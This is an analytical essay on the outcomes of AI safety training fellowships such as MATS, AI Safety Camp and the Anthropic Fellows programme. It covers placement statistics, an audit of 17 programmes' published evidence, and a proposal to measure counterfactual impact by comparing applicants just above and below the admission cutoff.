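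*Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reported that about 80% of alumni were in AI safety or security, and that 446 fellows had taken part over four years. Neither that figure nor the current 75% comes with a count of the alumni it is based on. If 75% applies to all 446 fellows, that is about 330 people, equal to 30% of the 1,100 McAleese counted in the field in 2025. Some of the 330 are probably independent researchers and doctoral students, whom a list of organisations mostly leaves out. Even so, a large part of the field seems to have passed through MATS.

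Some fellows go on to capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful. Someone at MATS wrote on LessWrong that alumni in safety roles outnumbered those in capabilities roles by 8 to 1 in the programme's long-term career data, but did not give the underlying numbers. If the ratio covers the same alumni as the 75% figure for safety work, about 9% work on capabilities and 16% do something else. In the 2024 survey, there was one respondent in capabilities for every 35 with a job or internship in safety. A higher ratio in the survey would be expected if people who had left safety tended not to reply.

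Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers more programmes. Clay collected the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS, and estimated that around 80% of alumni were still in AI safety. He extracted the data with AI tools and judged by eye who counted as still in AI safety, without a formal definition, and he warned readers to treat the result as a rough indication. His sample also leaves out anyone who didn't list the fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who have left the field have less reason to list it.

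Clay's data on repeat fellowships are probably more reliable, since he didn't have to decide what counts as AI safety. He found that 12.4% of the 647 had done another fellowship beforehand and 11.1% did one afterwards. If the 12.4% rate holds for the 2,000 to 2,500 people expected to finish fellowships in 2026, 250 to 300 of them had done one before.

An 80% success rate can hardly apply to all of those programmes. It would mean 1,600 to 2,000 fellows from a single year working in AI safety, when McAleese found only 1,100 people in the field the year before. Employers can't have created that many posts so quickly, even if his count was much too low. Either most programmes place a far smaller share of their fellows than MATS does, or many of their alumni are studying, living on short grants or doing another fellowship.

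Anthropic gives a narrower figure that is easier to interpret. It says that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company to work full-time on AI safety. An earlier Anthropic job advert said that over 40% had received a full-time offer, but some people turn offers down. If the 35% rate applied to all 200 fellows so far, about 70 would have joined, which is a large number compared with the 119 safety staff Glass.ai found at the company.

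The estimate for AI Safety Camp, which has run since 2018 on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, is much lower. *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, an outside evaluation that the camp paid for, compared how much safety research 101 participants did before and after the camp, then judged whether those who did more would have succeeded without it. The evaluators' best estimate, with 70% confidence, was that the camp turned 5–10% of participants into researchers. Their most cautious calculation, which assumed that nobody who ignored the survey had become a researcher because of the camp, gave 4 people out of 249.

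| Group | Reported outcome | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| MATS alumni, 2024 | 78% working on alignment | 72 survey respondents |
| MATS alumni before 2026 | 75% working in the field | Number not given |
| Nine fellowships | About 80% still in AI safety | LinkedIn profiles, judged by eye |
| Anthropic fellows | Over 35% joined Anthropic's safety work | Past cohorts, number not given |
| AI Safety Camp | 5–10% became researchers because of it | Survey and 101 careers |

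AI Safety Camp's evaluators tried to exclude people who would have become researchers anyway, while the other figures include them, so the last row isn't evidence that the camp did worse than the other programmes. MATS's 75% would also fall with the same correction, though nobody knows how far.

### An audit of 17 programmes

In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety, audited the results that 17 training programmes had published. The programmes included MATS, the Anthropic Fellows programme, AI Safety Camp and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses. She used AI for the first search and checked every figure against the programme's own page.

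| What the programme had published or done | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group or follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost of each successful outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of its survey | 2 |
| Caveats alongside its main figure | 2 |

Programmes that discussed what would have happened without them relied on participants' own answers. But each programme rejected most of its applicants after scoring them and still had their contact details, so it could have found out what those applicants did next.

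Some published figures were hard to interpret. BlueDot reported that 25% of its graduates found "impactful roles" within six months, without defining the term or giving the number of graduates. Talos, a governance fellowship, gave both numbers, 58 of 83 alumni, but only in an appeal for donations. Thomas-Walters noticed that the programmes with the most money tended to share the least detail. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that AI Safety Camp had commissioned its outside assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded programmes had less reason to. That is probably true, but it also means that donors were willing to give without such evidence. Thomas-Walters estimated that at least $70 million had been spent on these programmes.

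ML4Good, which runs eight-day residential courses (*ML4Good Summer 2026 Bootcamps*, 2026), responded by publishing an assessment it had previously shown only to a funder. The assessment gives a response rate, an estimate for people who didn't respond, the full cost of each outcome and a list of caveats. It has no comparison group, but ML4Good said it would aim for one with its next cohort. So at least one programme had better evidence than its website suggested, and others may too.

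### When a placement adds somebody to the field

Thomas-Walters argues that a former fellow's job counts as growth in the field only if the person would not have entered AI safety without the programme and the employer would not otherwise have filled the post with someone equally good. If either condition fails, she thinks the programme has moved a person around instead of adding one.

A programme's placement rate can be much higher than the share of fellows it adds to the field. Suppose, hypothetically, that 75 of 100 fellows end up in safety jobs, but 50 of them would have done so anyway. If employers would have filled 15 of the other 25 posts with equally good people, the programme has added 10 researchers, despite its 75% placement rate. With MATS's current stipend and computing budget, supporting all 100 fellows would cost over $430,000 per added researcher.

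There is some evidence that many fellows would have entered the field anyway. Thomas-Walters points out that 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend, and she thinks such motivated people are the most likely to have found another way in. But a physicist like Dev might be willing to work unpaid and still fail to become an alignment researcher, because nobody experienced has time to mentor him and look at his experiments. Jamie Bernardi, who ran BlueDot's AI safety course, gave a better reason to doubt that programmes produce researchers when he observed in 2024 that people take a course because they already care about its subject.

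Former fellows often credit MATS. In its alumni survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without the programme, though this combined figure doesn't show how many chose "possibly", the weaker answer. Jesse Hoogland, the founder of Timaeus, thought his organisation's research agenda would probably have emerged anyway, but that MATS had brought it forward by more than a year. Kidd has said that without MATS, junior researchers would probably move to a research hub on a grant and hope that a mentor answered their emails. Some would presumably have succeeded that way, but more slowly.

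Almost nobody has tried to find out whether employers would have filled the posts anyway. The closest example Thomas-Walters found was 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 cases where its headhunting led an organisation to hire a candidate it wasn't otherwise considering. The answer surely depends on the type of job. Kairos and Constellation, the nonprofits behind the 2026 residency for generalists, say research posts often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other posts may attract hundreds of applicants but no more than five who meet the main requirements. Their claim rests on their own experience and on anecdotes from organisations they know, and they made it while promoting the residency. If it is roughly right, a fellowship that trains one more good researcher mostly changes who gets a research post, while a programme that trains a good head of operations may fill a post that would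 have stayed empty.

The condition about posts is a little too strict. Suppose Ana gets a job that Dev would otherwise have got, and Dev then takes a post at a nonprofit that had found no other suitable candidate. The institute would have hired someone equally good without the fellowship, but the field still gains a researcher. As with vacated posts, the result depends on where the chain of moves ends. A fellow can also found an organisation, as Marius Hobbhahn did with Apollo, and so create jobs instead of taking one that someone else would have filled.

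### Comparing applicants just above and just below the line

To estimate how many fellows would have entered AI safety anyway, Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one. The two groups should be about equally good, so a difference in their later careers is probably due to the programme.

1. Decide in advance what counts as success. She suggests full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a second measure.
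2. Take the scores from a past application round, along with the score an applicant needed to get in.
3. Pick out the applicants close to that cutoff on either side.
4. Look up what they are doing now on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings, so that the result doesn't depend on who answers a survey. Ideally the person who classifies the careers doesn't know who got in.
5. Compare the two groups.

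With enough applicants, an evaluator can use a more exact method called regression discontinuity. Let S be an applicant's score, c the cutoff, and Y equal 1 if the applicant later works on AI safety and 0 if not. The programme's effect at the cutoff is

effect = E[Y | S just above c] − E[Y | S just below c]

where E means the average expected in each group. People with higher scores are more likely to enter the field with or without a fellowship, so the evaluator fits one line to the outcomes below the cutoff and another to those above it. The gap between the lines at the cutoff is the estimated effect.

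The method works best if scores near the cutoff are mostly noise, and they seem to be. One senior researcher reviewed his early ratings of 60 junior researchers and found that the later changes in those ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. He had first rated the two who did best as "somewhat above average" and "below average".

The most obvious difficulty is that cohorts are small. Suppose 24 of 30 people just above the cutoff later work on AI safety, against 18 of 30 just below it. The gap is 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 43, so the programme might have had no effect or a very large one. A small study that finds no clear difference therefore doesn't prove that the programme failed. A study would need about 80 people in each group to detect a real 20-point gap four times out of five, and nearly 300 in each to detect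 a 10-point gap. Thomas-Walters suggests pooling several programmes, which would give a more precise average but less information about any one of them.

MATS could measure its effect better than her figure of 60 fellows a cohort implies. In summer 2026, it made offers to 126 people and put 63 on the waiting list. If 80% of the first group and 60% of the second were later in the field, the gap would be 20 points, give or take 14. This simple comparison would somewhat overstate the programme's effect, because many of the 126 were well above the cutoff for an offer.

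The admission cutoff is harder to find at MATS than at a programme that ranks everyone on a single list, because each mentor or team ranks its own applicants and MATS matches those rankings with the applicants' preferences. There was a clear cutoff earlier in the process on the empirical track, where MATS gave each applicant a combined score (50% research skills, 35% technical ability and 15% soft skills) and sent roughly the top 600 to mentors. But few people just above that cutoff can have received an offer. If only 5% did, a fellowship that raised someone's chance of a safety career by 20 percentage points would produce a gap of one point between applicants just above and just below the cutoff. An evaluator would do better to compare the last person each mentor accepted with the first person on that mentor's waiting list.

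Rejected applicants can also reapply to MATS or join a similar fellowship during the 18 months. If they do, the comparison would measure only what MATS adds beyond the next-best option, which could be near zero even if the fellowships together brought many people into AI safety.

The comparison can also exaggerate how many people a programme adds. Suppose Ana is the last person MATS accepts and Dev the first it turns away. They later apply for the same job, and Ana gets it because of her mentor's reference. Ana counts as a success for the fellows and Dev as a failure for the near misses, so the fellowship appears to work very well. But one of them would have had that job anyway, so the field is no larger. Checking for this would mean asking employers who else was on the shortlist and what they would have done if the fellow hadn't applied. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers roughly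 that question when they make a hire.

Programmes would also need to deal with consent. Applicants provided personal information to be considered for fellowships, and studying their careers is a different purpose. According to Thomas-Walters, a programme should either ask past applicants for permission or document a legitimate interest in the research, and then analyse the data without names. For future rounds, a consent checkbox on the application form would be enough.

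The comparison also provides little evidence about the strongest fellows, who were never close to rejection. Someone who has worked with ML4Good said its courses run mostly for the sake of the best three of about 15 participants, who may achieve more than the other 12 combined. Another reader suggested that one person in a cohort of 60 might account for about half of its impact. Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without help, so a programme may make the most difference to people near the cutoff. Her reply is persuasive for a count of researchers, but less so for founders. If one fellow starts an organisation that employs 20 people, the comparison counts only one person working on AI safety, and it would miss even that person if he had been far above the cutoff.

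### Kidd's replies

Kidd's main reply to the audit was that MATS aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that getting people hired who otherwise wouldn't be is a secondary goal. MATS deliberately picks the strongest applicants, many of whom might enter the field without it.

Training programmes can add researchers by getting people into the field sooner, even if every fellow would have entered eventually. If 200 people a year start six months earlier than they would have, the field has about 100 more people at any given time, provided employers have posts for them. The evidence for such a gain is thin. In the alumni survey, 10% said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months and 14% by one to six months, but publishing earlier doesn't necessarily mean getting a job earlier. Thomas-Walters pointed out that the time to a first safety job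 is easy to observe, so comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place could test Kidd's claim directly.

Other readers suggested giving some places by lottery among the best applicants, which would provide stronger evidence than old application scores. Kidd objected that mentors choose the fellows and might stop volunteering if MATS assigned them people they hadn't picked. Mentors are unpaid, he said, and good ones are much scarcer than good fellows. He also thought there might be only a few years left before AI matches human abilities, so each cohort matters, and that MATS's most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear.

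These objections to a lottery are reasonable, but they don't apply to the near-miss comparison. It uses finished rounds, so no mentor has to accept anyone, and for older cohorts the 18 months have already passed.

Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had carried out several detailed investigations of MATS's effects without publishing them. These may well contain better evidence than anything public. However, a funder can reasonably back a programme because it looks better than the alternatives, without measuring how many fellows would have entered the field anyway, and outsiders can't tell whether Coefficient Giving measured this. Kidd agreed that evaluation by a capable independent team would be preferable, but thought the team would need people who understand AI safety strategy, and the field's grantmakers are already struggling to hire them.

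### Selection as a service to employers

A programme that taught its fellows nothing could still be useful to employers. One reader of the audit argued that employers can learn something about a candidate from their place on a competitive fellowship, which saves the cost of finding it out themselves. Thomas-Walters agreed, and suggested asking hiring managers how much they would otherwise have spent to find the same person.

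Former MATS fellows give some support to this. In a survey that MATS ran in the third quarter of 2025, 32 of the 123 respondents credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills, 30 mentioned a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. An unsigned analysis of the survey concludes that direct gains in skill mattered less than connections and credentials. Skills were the most common single answer in its table, but the other three together received more than twice as many mentions. The respondents were probably among the more successful and engaged alumni, and they may not know why an employer chose them.

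The same analysis is a poor source for where alumni work. Its table implies that about 95% of respondents were at AI safety organisations and about 81% at frontier labs, which can't both be right if the columns record separate types of employer. Its written summary gives the share at AI safety organisations as 50% to 80% or more, depending on the cohort.

Training programmes can increase the number of researchers just by selecting people well. Some employers would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire, and Teichman's interviewees trusted candidates whom a colleague had already worked with. If a mentor's reference after a three-month fellowship persuades such an employer to fill a post that would otherwise have stayed empty, the fellowship has added a researcher, even if that person was just as capable when they applied. If the employer would otherwise have hired another candidate,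 the reference has only changed who got the job.
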